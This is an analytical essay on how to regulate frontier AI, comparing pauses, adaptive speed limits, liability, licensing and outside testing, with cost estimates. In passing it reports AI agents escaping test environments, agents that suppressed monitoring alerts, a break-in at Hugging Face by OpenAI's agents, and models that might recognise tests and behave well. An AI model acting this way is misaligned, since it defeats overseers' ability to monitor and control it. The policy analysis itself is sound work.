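*The Right Way to Regulate AI* (Gans, 2024) recommends more small-scale experiments instead of a pause, so that people find the harms while they can still limit the damage. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) proposes a similar policy, in which a regulator first decides whether developers may release a system at once or must test it in a controlled setting, and then uses the results to approve or withdraw it. Supporters of a pause have to explain why people could not learn as much from such trials while giving up less. This is easiest to explain for open-weight models, because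 nobody can recall them after a bad trial.

### A speed limit that moves with the evidence

In practice, people learn both from using a technology and from the passage of time. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, include both kinds of learning in one model. In each period, a firm decides how far to scale up a technology, and it can never scale back. The regulator knows at most as much as the firm and cannot tell how the firm learns. It knows only that, compared with society, the firm suffers less if the technology is bad or gains more if it is good. The regulator can use taxes, subsidies or bans.

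Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the rule that does best when everything the regulator doesn't know turns out as badly as possible. They find that this rule is an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period based on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the cap at the speed it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information.

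No rule can guarantee more than the regulator could achieve by steering the technology itself, because the firm may know nothing the regulator doesn't. The harder part of the proof is showing that the cap always achieves at least as much. Under a cap, the firm can depart from the regulator's plan only by going more slowly. Since the firm is keener to scale up than society is, it will slow down only for a reason that would persuade society too. Holding back keeps open the option of stopping if worse news arrives.

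Their second theorem shows that, if the technology has a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only rule among those with the best worst-case guarantee that the regulator would never have reason to replace. Some other rules offer the same guarantee, but they combine the same cap with a reward for moving up towards it. Once the firm is part of the way there, the regulator would do better to cancel the reward.

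*Robust Technology Regulation*, an earlier paper by Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), helps explain why a cap can be safer than a tax. Koh and Sanguanmoo warn that if harms are rare and extreme, each step without a disaster makes a developer a little more confident. The developer may then keep paying the tax and scaling up when a regulator with the same evidence would have stopped. In the worst case, society's losses have no upper limit. The warning applies to the quiet years in Acemoglu and Lensman's model, because those years would look the same if a disaster were coming.

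These results protect a regulator that knows too little about the firm, but not one that misjudges the danger. To set the cap, the regulator still has to estimate the probability of harm and the size of the loss, and people dispute both. The model also has a single firm, no foreign rival and a penalty so large that nobody would break the rule. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. Their work supports pacing over a fixed halt if governments can set and enforce such limits.

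### What happens during and after a pause

In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, examines what a laboratory does with the extra time. The paper models the period between an AI that fully automates software engineering and one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every mental task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 percent chance that humans irreversibly lose control of AI. Both figures come from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind "AI 2027".

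In this model, operating a capable AI system adds some risk every month, and each advance to a stronger system adds more, however long the advance takes. A pause removes only the second kind of risk while it lasts. If the laboratory learns nothing during the pause and has a fixed amount of computing power, the pause only prolongs exposure to the current system, which adds that system's monthly risk multiplied by the number of months.

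In the scenario, computing power doubles every six months, so a laboratory comes out of a one-year pause with four times as much and can catch up quickly. It then spends less time with each of the later, more dangerous models before the period ends. A year-long pause at the start therefore lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to about 70 percent, even if nobody learns anything from it. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the probability instead.

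That five-point gain is unwise to rely on because it depends on the assumption that an advance is no more dangerous when the laboratory hurries, and a laboratory that is catching up will hurry. Many people who worry about pauses expect unused chips to pile up and then produce a sudden jump in capability. Gan accepts that catching up could add risk if hazard rises more than proportionally with speed.

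The best results come from a plan he calls learn-then-replay. The laboratory devotes all its computing power to safety research for a year, then follows its original development path one year late. Because its computing power has quadrupled, development takes an eighth of the total instead of half, and the rest goes to more safety research. The probability of catastrophe falls to 2 percent if safety research is as productive as the scenario assumes, and to 8 percent if it is only 69 percent as productive.

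The laboratory serves no customers until month 30, so they lose all the value of its services in the first two years and 13 percent of the value over five years. In a milder version, the laboratory spends seven and a half months learning and keeps some computing power for customers. They then lose 4.1 percent of the value over five years, and the remaining risk is 8 percent if research is as productive as assumed.

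The scenario's 75 percent risk of losing control of AI is higher than in the moderate case. The model's conditions still apply to smaller risks. Extra time helps only if researchers use it to develop protections, and if what they learn from today's models still works on later ones. But if every hazard in the scenario were scaled down so that the risk at full speed was 10 percent, the same plan would leave less than 1 percent. It would remove about nine percentage points of risk instead of 67, and customers would give up just as much.

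The value of time is also largely an input to the model. The AI Futures Project judged that strict outside oversight would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 percent. Gan represents that oversight as a 12-month pause and works backwards to estimate that one month of safety research at the usual level removes 8.3 percent of all later danger. Nobody has measured this rate, and if research is half as productive, no policy can meet both the risk ceiling in his scenario and a 12-month limit on delay.

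A companion paper, Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), comes closer to the moderate argument. It includes a case in which the risk at full speed is 25 percent. Shifting computing power from customers to safety research, mostly early on, cuts the risk to 14 percent without delaying any new capability. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the period. For the same loss of services, the best rule Gan tested that also slowed capability research lowered the risk by less than one additional percentage point. This result matters to the case for a slowdown because it suggests that a government might get much of the benefit by changing what laboratories work on, without making them wait.

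### Whether 2023 was too early

Amodei's argument for slowing down now depends on a similar view of what the time is for. He thinks a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because researchers had too little to study. Models then could not act coherently as agents and were not capable of much deception or hacking. Trying to solve their alignment problems, he writes, felt like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. Researchers can now learn a great deal from current models about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. He believes that spending an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

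Li Gan's calculations show that postponing a pause makes sense only if safety research becomes more productive and earlier lessons lose value. In his scenario, it is best to start a year-long pause immediately if early lessons keep their full value, even when safety research becomes three times as productive along the way. If half the early knowledge is also lost as models improve, the best starting date moves to month nine, and the pause then lowers the probability of catastrophe by 48 percentage points instead of 45. Amodei's comparison with bacteria implies extreme forms of both conditions, but he offers it as an analogy, not as evidence. Gan's scenario also begins with a far more capable AI than anyone had in 2023, so it tests the logic of waiting but does not show whether 2023 was the right time for a pause.

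In June 2026, Koh and Sanguanmoo also thought the 2023 call for a pause looked premature in hindsight. More powerful systems had not caused significant harm, and people had learned a lot from continued scaling. But a good outcome does not show that the decision was right. In the worked example, immediate release turns out well nine times in ten, yet is the wrong choice if waiting has an even chance of revealing the truth.

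The 2023 letter also called for laboratories and independent experts to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols, which outsiders would then audit. People can write rules for isolating a test environment before they have a model that can escape from one.

A developer could also use Amodei's reasoning to postpone a pause indefinitely, because next year's models will always be more informative than this year's. The right time to pause is presumably when models are capable enough for researchers to learn something from them but not yet too dangerous to study. The break-in at Hugging Face suggests that this period may be short.

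### How to tell whether the time was well used

Acemoglu and Lensman's example shows that a year without a disaster would be poor evidence. Spending on safety research isn't much better evidence, since some of that research also makes models more capable, and outsiders find it hard to tell safety work from capabilities work.

Outside evaluators could instead choose the measurements before a slowdown begins. They could give agents the same tasks at the start and end of the slowdown, and count how often the agents leave the test environment or tamper with the scoring. They could also plant misbehaviour to see how much the developer's monitoring catches. The most telling result would be a safety method developed on one model that still works on the next, stronger one. In Gan's scenario, at the productivity he assumes, learning first no longer meets both his risk ceiling and his deadline if half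 of what researchers learn is lost as models improve.

Progress on alignment would be little evidence that the other harms had become less likely. If a government slows AI because of cyberattacks, it should check how many hospitals and power companies have fixed known security flaws and made offline backups. For biological misuse, it should check whether DNA manufacturers screen their orders and whether skilled testers can still get around a model's safeguards. All these checks could begin without a pause in AI development, and only the safeguard tests require access to a frontier model.

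If six months bring no measurable progress, the government should lower its estimate of what another six would achieve. It could change what the laboratories do with the time, or end the slowdown, but it would need a new reason to extend it. If researchers find a real danger that they cannot fix, the wait has been useful, provided that the government is willing to act on what they found. In the worked example, all the gain from learning comes from the one case in ten in which the government decides not to release the technology. A pause that ends on a fixed date, after which developers may release whatever they have, gives up that gain. Such a pause is worth 36, compared with 40 for releasing at once, unless the technology has become safer in the meantime.

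## Why binding rules, and which kinds of rule and slowdown

Extra time is useful only if someone acts on what researchers learn during it. Developers could do so voluntarily, and the fear of lawsuits or of losing customers might push them to. Supporters of the moderate argument think this pressure is too weak, for reasons long established in economics.

### Why markets and lawsuits may fall short

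Customers can punish a company whose product harms them, but a blackout caused by an AI system mostly harms people who never bought it. Competition adds to the problem. Suppose that five laboratories can each win $2 billion of business from the others by skipping inexpensive safety work. Each one that skips it adds one percentage point to the chance of a $500 billion cyberattack. That is an expected loss of $5 billion, of which the laboratory bears a tenth. Skipping the work gains it $2 billion and costs it $0.5 billion, so all five skip it. Their gains and losses of business then cancel out, and the world has taken on an expected loss of $25 billion. All five would be better off if a law required the work, even though any one of them would lose by doing it alone.

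Courts could correct this by making the laboratories pay. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell asked when the threat of a lawsuit controls risk better than a rule does. Two of his four tests, who knows more about the risk and what each system costs to run, usually favour liability. The other two, whether the injurer could pay for the harm and whether it might escape suit, favour regulation.

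Developers know much more than any regulator about how they train and test their models. Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, grants that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs. But developers don't know everything. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. Developers also don't know how well hospitals and power companies protect themselves, but a government agency that collects reports from all of them might.

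Some companies could pay for more harm than others. Alphabet, which is worth trillions of dollars, could cover a $500 billion loss, at least on paper. A start-up that publishes an open-weight model could not, and no company could pay for 80 million deaths.

The biggest problem is that developers may escape being sued. Victims would have to show whose model the attackers used, which criminals seldom reveal. If the model was open-weight, someone may have altered it since its release. The drug company Merck estimated that the NotPetya attack cost it $1.4 billion. It had no realistic way to collect from the Russian attackers and spent years in court against its own insurers.

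The effects of these two problems multiply. Suppose a company can pay at most A, which is less than the loss L, and the chance that victims sue and win is s. A safety measure that cuts the probability of the loss by d is then worth d × L to society but only d × s × A to the company. In the earlier illustration, cutting the chance of the $500 billion cyberattack by five percentage points was worth $25 billion to society. A company worth $50 billion, with a one-in-five chance of being sued and losing, would pay at most $500 million for the same cut.

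Liability is usually cheaper to run than regulation because trials cost money only after something goes wrong, while inspectors draw salaries every year. The difference is smaller for frontier AI because a regulator would supervise only a handful of companies, whereas a worldwide cyberattack could lead thousands of plaintiffs to sue in dozens of countries. Overall, Shavell's tests favour regulation for an attack of that size and liability for smaller harms with a known culprit, such as the break-in at Hugging Face.

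California is now testing liability on that case. On 16 November 2026 its attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). Bonta calls the company a public nuisance under state law and wants a judge to make it change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. The state considers the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*), and Bonta called it one of "80 known incidents" (The Straits Times, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major laboratory has found.

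If Bonta wins over a break-in that did little damage, the case will show that a court can intervene before a catastrophe. But the case is unusually easy to bring, because OpenAI announced the break-in itself and nobody disputes whose agents were responsible. An order would also bind only OpenAI. And if disclosure leads to a lawsuit, other companies have a reason to disclose less, unless the law requires them to report.

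Lawmakers can combine the two systems. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in the US Congress, includes both safety standards and liability for unintended actions that a developer's models take against third parties (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). This liability would help the victims of a runaway agent more than the victims of a criminal who used a model as intended.

### What companies have done voluntarily

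Anthropic's record shows what voluntary restraint can do and what its limits are. In 2023 the company promised to pause if its models' capabilities outpaced its safety measures. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, which the organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* criticise. We would expect this reversal from the example of the five laboratories, because a company that stops alone loses business and removes only its own share of the danger.

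Anthropic has still made some sacrifices since then. It delayed the first stage of training its next model from November to January and used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). It will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one, which is less than a quarter of the 60 to 90 days Amodei recommends.

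In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that good practices spread through a "Race to the Top". He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice attracted them to Anthropic. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always take more interest in it. This is his own account, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that are easy to adopt and visible to recruits, and less so for giving up several months of a lead. Amodei doesn't rely on it either. In a passage quoted by Stanton (2026) in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, he warns that "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

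### Reporting and outside testing

The mildest binding rule requires developers to report when a model escapes its test environment or contributes to serious harm. It needs no end date because the burden is so small. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes laws in California, New York and Illinois that require published safety plans and some form of incident reporting. California's law, SB 53, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. That is a small fraction of the losses in the moderate argument, so reports under the law should include warnings of something larger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a frontier developer.

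Reporting is useful mainly because it provides evidence for later decisions, though it prevents few disasters directly. Japan, for example, could count its data leaks only because companies there must report them. Even someone who puts the chance of a catastrophe below 1 percent can support reporting, partly to find out whether that estimate is right. Amodei would go further and require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a frontier model or begins using one internally.

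The next kind of rule is a duty to undergo outside testing, which usually starts when the computing power used to train a model passes a threshold. Once a class of models has become routine, a government can end the duty for that class by raising the threshold. The first of the three steps in Amodei's September plan is for every frontier company to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic has begun to do this. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has since set a deadline of 31 December for frontier developers to hire external safety auditors.

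Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act also relies mainly on outside checks. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes the original version, which set duties that grew with the developer's size, including independent audits. The revised version would let the government block dangerous models but sets no binding federal safety standards, so much would depend on what the auditors chose to test for.

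Testing can be worthwhile for any harm a test can detect in advance, such as help with pathogens or skill at hacking, but it does little about job loss.

### Approval before release

A test changes the outcome only if somebody can act on a bad result. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system that requires approval before developers release an advanced model. In June Amodei proposed a similar system modeled on aircraft certification. Outside experts would test models for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, and the government could block or reverse a release. By November he also wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use, under a defined procedure that prevents secretive or arbitrary decisions.

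The United States already has something like licensing without a statute. A June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary framework that gives the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) describes this as licensing in practice, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise it. The main gain from a statute would be published criteria, since as of early November the administration was refusing to release information about its framework.

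The European Union doesn't license models in advance, but since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to formally investigate Anthropic and OpenAI over agents that got out of test environments. Some lawyers believe the law's exemption for research covers such tests. If they are right, the EU can penalise a company for what it sells but not for accidents in its laboratory, which are the best-documented incidents so far.

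Approval systems also differ in who bears the burden of proof. Under a licence, the developer must show that a model meets the standard. A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have put the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage.

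The threshold for damage is low enough for the moderate argument, but the word "imminent" makes the standard too strict. If a model had a 2 percent chance of causing an epidemic within ten years and could not be made safer, it would be well worth stopping, yet few judges would call that epidemic imminent. A standard that suits this argument would be based on the size of the expected harm.

### Pauses that depend on a danger sign

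A conditional pause starts when a specified danger sign appears and ends when the developer provides specified evidence of safety. For example, a government could suspend a model's release if outside testers got working instructions for making a pathogen from it, and lift the suspension once equally skilled testers had tried for a month and failed.

People who think catastrophe fairly unlikely have a particular reason to like this design, because the danger sign changes the odds. Suppose there is a 2 percent chance that a new model is dangerous enough to cause a catastrophe. A test flags 90 percent of dangerous models and, by mistake, 5 percent of safe ones. If the test flags this model,

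chance of danger = (0.02 × 0.9) / (0.02 × 0.9 + 0.98 × 0.05) ≈ 27 percent

If the model passes, the chance drops to about 0.2 percent. The government would hold back about one model in 15, in cases where even a sceptic ought to be worried. An unconditional pause would hold back all 15 and stop researchers from studying the more capable models that conditional rules let developers build.

Several American proposals would create the power to start such a pause. The SAFE AI Act contains what Representative Sara Jacobs calls "targeted emergency authority" to stop dangerous models (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). Two congressmen introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the week OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle,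 suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH*, 2026), and it would let the government order a shutdown (Baeza Garcia, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*, 2026). A kill switch would not work on open-weight models already in circulation.

A pause that covers only public release would also have missed the Hugging Face break-in, which began in OpenAI's own test environment. The SAFE AI Act addresses this by placing government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal use and before release.

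### Limits on pace

Tests and conditional pauses apply to one model at a time. Amodei's fourth and fifth principles address the speed of the whole industry, because he fears that models will soon improve their successors faster than people can check them. The fourth is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI. It could require companies to wait before using a significantly more capable model to develop the next one.

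Suppose a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and each model lets its researchers work 20 percent faster than the last. If they had to wait 14 days before using each new model, the company would do about 2 percent less research over those 120 days. A 90-day wait would reduce its research by 12.5 percent. If each model instead tripled the speed of research, the same waits would reduce it by about 8 and 50 percent. A fixed wait therefore slows a company very little while AI contributes modestly, and much more once AI does most of the research. This is useful in a rule meant to prevent a runaway process, though a 14-day wait has a small effect in either case.

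His fifth principle is a limit on how fast capabilities advance across the industry. It resembles the second step of his September plan, in which companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits to unchecked progress. He notes that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because an agreement between rivals to hold back their products could violate competition law. His third step, coordination with authoritarian governments, depends on whether anyone can verify compliance.

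The SAFE AI Act is the first bill in Congress to directly address the pace of AI development. It would allow CAISI, the US government's centre for AI standards, to make companies specify and keep to limits on the growth of capabilities or on the inputs to development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would take effect only after 18 months. None of the three bills is law. Stanton quotes Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, who expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation that Congress passes.

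The strict outside oversight that the AI Futures Project assessed also counts as a limit on pace, since Li Gan treated it as a 12-month pause. The project estimated that this oversight would remove a little under half the risk. If that proportion also holds for a reader who puts the risk at 5 percent, oversight would lower it by a little over two percentage points.

Regulators need something to measure, and one of the two main candidates is the probability of catastrophe that a developer creates in a given period. A risk ceiling would cap this probability. It is the quantity people care about, but nobody can measure it. A ceiling for each company also has to account for the number of companies. If five developers each kept to a 1 percent chance per year, together they would create about a 40 percent chance of catastrophe over a decade.

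Computing power is much easier to measure. The EU presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and California's law starts at 10²⁶. Both thresholds trigger duties rather than cap training. A government could turn one into a cap, but as developers learn to get more from the same chips, a fixed cap would restrain capabilities less each year. A limit on pace should start when capabilities are advancing faster than evaluators can test them, and loosen when evaluators catch up.

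### Development pauses and bans

The 2023 open letter called for an immediate development pause that could end after six months, whether or not the danger had changed. Marcus's pause has no end date and would last until a condition is met. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and that safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

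The strictest proposal in Congress is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development, and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, argued in November that the definition would criminalise AI that people already use. By then Casar was prioritising a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement.

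A ban doesn't end when a developer supplies better evidence, so its supporters have to believe that such evidence is unlikely to appear or that the possible loss is too large to risk. Unlike people who expect extinction, someone who expects a limited catastrophe with moderate probability can't claim either with much confidence. Casar's narrower ban is easier for that person to defend, because it would leave ordinary research and existing products alone, and a later law could lift it once researchers knew how to supervise the banned process.

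### Whether the rules would protect the leading companies

The most common complaint about Amodei's plan is that it would help Anthropic. Economists call it regulatory capture when an industry bends its own regulation to suit itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes Amodei is sincere but thinks every part of the plan benefits his company, and expects him to revise any part that gets in the company's way. He notes that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk reacted favourably.

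Karpf is most specific about the embedded evaluators. Banks have supervisors on their premises because governments require them and can impose heavy fines. Evaluators whom a company invites in have neither a legal requirement nor the threat of fines behind them. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise junior jobs at around $400,000 a year. If the evaluators earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in the company, and if they earn a fifth of that, they will soon apply for jobs at the company. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

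Alexander denies that warnings about AI are a scheme to win friendly regulation, and calls such a scheme "incredibly dumb". Amodei was debating the danger from superintelligence in 2013, when he had no job in technology. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said publicly that he hoped competing organisations could learn to cooperate on safety. That year he also hired an adviser who proposed a coalition of laboratories under an international body. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, kept asking how this would help the company win.

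This is good evidence about Amodei's motives, but regulatory capture doesn't require bad motives. An honest executive can easily come to believe that the best rule for the public is the one his company already follows. A rule's effect is also easier to check than the motive behind it. If compliance costs $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue loses 0.1% of it, while a company with $100 million loses 20% and may give up. Duties that grow with a developer's size, as in the original FRONTIER Act, largely remove the larger company's advantage.

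Capture can also produce rules that are too weak, and the evidence for this is stronger. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged Anthropic's leaked draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it is now. The draft also let laboratories pay their own evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the results. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, reported that Anthropic said it would revise the bill after safety advocates criticized it.

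If the danger is weak rules, the remedy is to stop companies from writing the rules or employing the evaluators. A government could employ the evaluators itself, as the SAFE AI Act would, or pay them from a levy on the industry and bar them from working for a developer for some years afterwards. Karpf also wants existing agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission to enforce the law more aggressively, which requires no new statute.

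Karpf also does not trust the present US government to regulate anything well, even with better-drafted rules. He would rather slow the industry through local fights over data centres until a later administration has rebuilt the necessary expertise. An incompetent or partisan government can do less harm with incident reports than with the power to decide which companies may release a model. People who share his doubt therefore have a reason to prefer the milder rules, and to insist on published criteria and court appeals for the stronger ones.

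### The objection that moderate rules stop too little

People who expect extinction have the opposite complaint. If the chance of extinction is one in five, a testing rule that removes a tenth of the risk leaves it at 18 percent. They also doubt that a pause which ends on good test results would end at the right time. Suppose a dangerous model in the earlier example could recognise a test and behave well, so that the test flagged only 10 percent of such models. A pass would then lower the chance of danger only from 2 percent to 1.9 percent, and the government would release the model on almost no evidence.

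Supporters of moderate rules should accept this point about testing, since a model that behaves differently under observation could also help cause a catastrophe short of extinction. Their rules can require evidence that doesn't depend on the model's behaviour alone, such as evidence from inspecting its internal workings, although the methods are still imperfect.

Their answer on timing is weaker. Amodei wrote in June that rules modelled on aviation might stop being enough, perhaps soon, if the most powerful systems came to resemble weapons-usable nuclear materials. He preferred to lay the foundations now and tighten the rules as new dangers appeared. That approach will not reassure someone who expects the decisive danger within two years, because most of the strongest bill in Congress would not take effect for 18 months.

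The two camps also disagree about whether a weak law leads to a stronger one. Hashim feared that Anthropic's bill could use up the present political opportunity and forestall stricter regulation. But a modest law can also make a strict one possible later, by creating the trained inspectors and incident records a government would need to run a pause. Which happens depends partly on the law's design. None of the three main bills would override stronger state laws, and Jacobs describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling".

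### Which rules the argument can justify

The table compares the rules using the break-even formula. All the costs and effects are invented for illustration, and the effect of the development pause is a generous guess. Each row except the ban includes the rules above it, since a ban would make most of them unnecessary. As before, 80 million deaths count as a loss of $80 trillion.

| Rule | Cost over ten years | Share of the risk removed | Chance needed per decade, $500 billion cyberattack | Chance needed, 80 million deaths | Chance needed to prefer it to the row above, 80 million deaths |
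|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | $1 billion | 2 percent | 10 percent | 0.06 percent | – |
| Outside testing | $10 billion | 10 percent | 20 percent | 0.13 percent | 0.14 percent |
| Approval and conditional deployment pauses | $40 billion | 20 percent | 40 percent | 0.25 percent | 0.4 percent |
| Limits on pace | $400 billion | 30 percent | Impossible | 1.7 percent | 4.5 percent |
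| Development pause | $1 trillion | 40 percent | Impossible | 3.1 percent | 7.5 percent |
| Permanent ban | $20 trillion | 80 percent | Impossible | 31 percent | 59 percent |

The last column matters most, because a government that already has the milder rules should ask what a stricter one would add. On these figures, anyone who gives an event that kills 80 million people at least a 1 percent chance per decade should support everything down to approval and conditional deployment pauses. Limits on pace are justified only if that chance is at least 4.5 percent. The AI experts in the 2022 tournament gave about 1.6 percent per decade to a catastrophe ten times as deadly, and they would presumably have given more to a smaller one, so limits on pace are a borderline case on their estimates. A permanent ban is justified only if the chance is above the moderate range.

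The cyberattack alone justifies much less. Someone who fears only that attack, and gives it a 20 percent chance, could barely justify testing. The case for anything stricter depends on adding several harms together or on taking the risk of mass deaths seriously. Most of these rules wouldn't prevent job loss, so it adds little to the case.

Open-weight models are an exception to the order of the table. Their release can't be undone, so requiring approval beforehand is worthwhile at a lower probability than it is for a model its developer can switch off.

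The argument can also justify writing a development pause into law without starting it now. On these figures, a person who puts the chance of the 80 million deaths at 2 percent today should vote against an immediate pause, but could consistently vote for a law that starts one if agreed danger signs raise the estimate above 7.5 percent.

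## What a slowdown costs

The last section's comparison of rules used invented costs, including $1 trillion for a development pause. Real estimates are hard to find. In *How much "benefit" does a pause/pace cost us?*, Guthmann (2026) reports having seen no great analysis of how much the world would lose per month if developers stopped or heavily slowed frontier training.

A slowdown can delay useful AI services, hold back progress in medicine and science, impose new duties on companies, and shrink a country's lead over its rivals. In the example used here, frontier developers stop training more capable models for six months, but everyone can keep using the models they already have.

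### AI services that arrive late

The best evidence on what AI is worth to its users comes from a survey. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked about 1,900 American users in March 2026 whether they would give up all AI tools for a month in return for a random sum between $1 and $500. They estimate that the average user would want $124.50, which comes to $172 billion a year for 115 million users. Nguyen, in *What is generative AI worth?*, puts the figure for July 2026 at $183 billion, up from $116 billion a year earlier.

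These figures come from answers to a hypothetical question and leave out companies' profits, any effect on scientific discovery and any harm AI does to other people. They may also be too low, because about 12 percent of users refused even $500 and the calculation doesn't count any amount they would have wanted above that.

A six-month slowdown would cost users only the value of the improvements they missed, not half of $183 billion. Some of the growth in value would continue, because people can take up existing models during a slowdown. Between July 2025 and March 2026, a little over half of the increase came from users valuing the tools more, and most of the rest came from new users. From March to July, the value per user fell slightly, so all the growth came from new users.

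Federal Reserve economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that most American firms use AI lightly or not at all, and that its effect on productivity has been small so far. Forecasts of its future effect vary widely. Bove (2026) cites a Penn Wharton Budget Model projection that AI will add 1.5 percent to output over the next decade, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that it could add up to three percentage points to productivity every year.

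Such forecasts can be used to estimate the cost of a delay. If AI's gains build up evenly over ten years and all of them arrive six months late, the total loss is half the yearly gain at the end of the decade. With American output at about $30 trillion, the Penn Wharton forecast implies a loss of about $225 billion. If AI instead added three percentage points to growth each year for ten years, output would be at least 30 percent higher, and the same delay would cost about $4.5 trillion. If developers catch up within six months of restarting, the loss in either case is only about a twentieth as large.

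David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI until March, goes much further and claims that stopping AI progress now would be "equivalent to halting the U.S. economy" because AI supplied 75 percent of growth in the first quarter (Fortune, 2026). But if output grows by 2 percent a year, 75 percent of that growth is only 1.5 percent of output, or about $450 billion. Part of that is spending on data centres, which is a cost of AI rather than a benefit, and some of the builders and electricians would find other work. The economist Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, reckons that the whole investment in AI equals only a year or two of economic growth, and thinks Americans should get more comfortable with losing that bet.

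Shareholders could still lose heavily. *Financial costs of an AI pause* (2026) estimates that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would fall by about 28 percent. The estimate ranges from 19 to 36 percent, depending on how much of the economy's growth comes from AI and how much of AI's value requires new training runs. It assumes a severe rule that slows progress fivefold and at first cuts training spending by 90 percent, in a world where economic growth would otherwise climb to 30 percent a year by 2040. Prices should fall much less if investors expect the slowdown to end after six months. Share prices also reflect expected profits from future services, so adding this loss to the others would count some money twice.

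### Medicine and science

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women provides some of the best measured evidence that AI helps patients. Gommers and colleagues reported the full results in The Lancet in January 2026. Radiologists who used AI to read mammograms detected 80.5 percent of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8 percent for two radiologists without it, and they raised no more false alarms. Cancers found between screenings were 12 percent less common in the AI group, but the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown that AI cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44 percent.

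The trial measured detection, not survival, so we can't tell from it how many deaths a delay would have caused. The software is a specialised image reader, so a pause on frontier models would not affect it. The trial began enrolling women in 2021, and the researchers then had to wait to see who developed cancer, which more capable AI would not have sped up.

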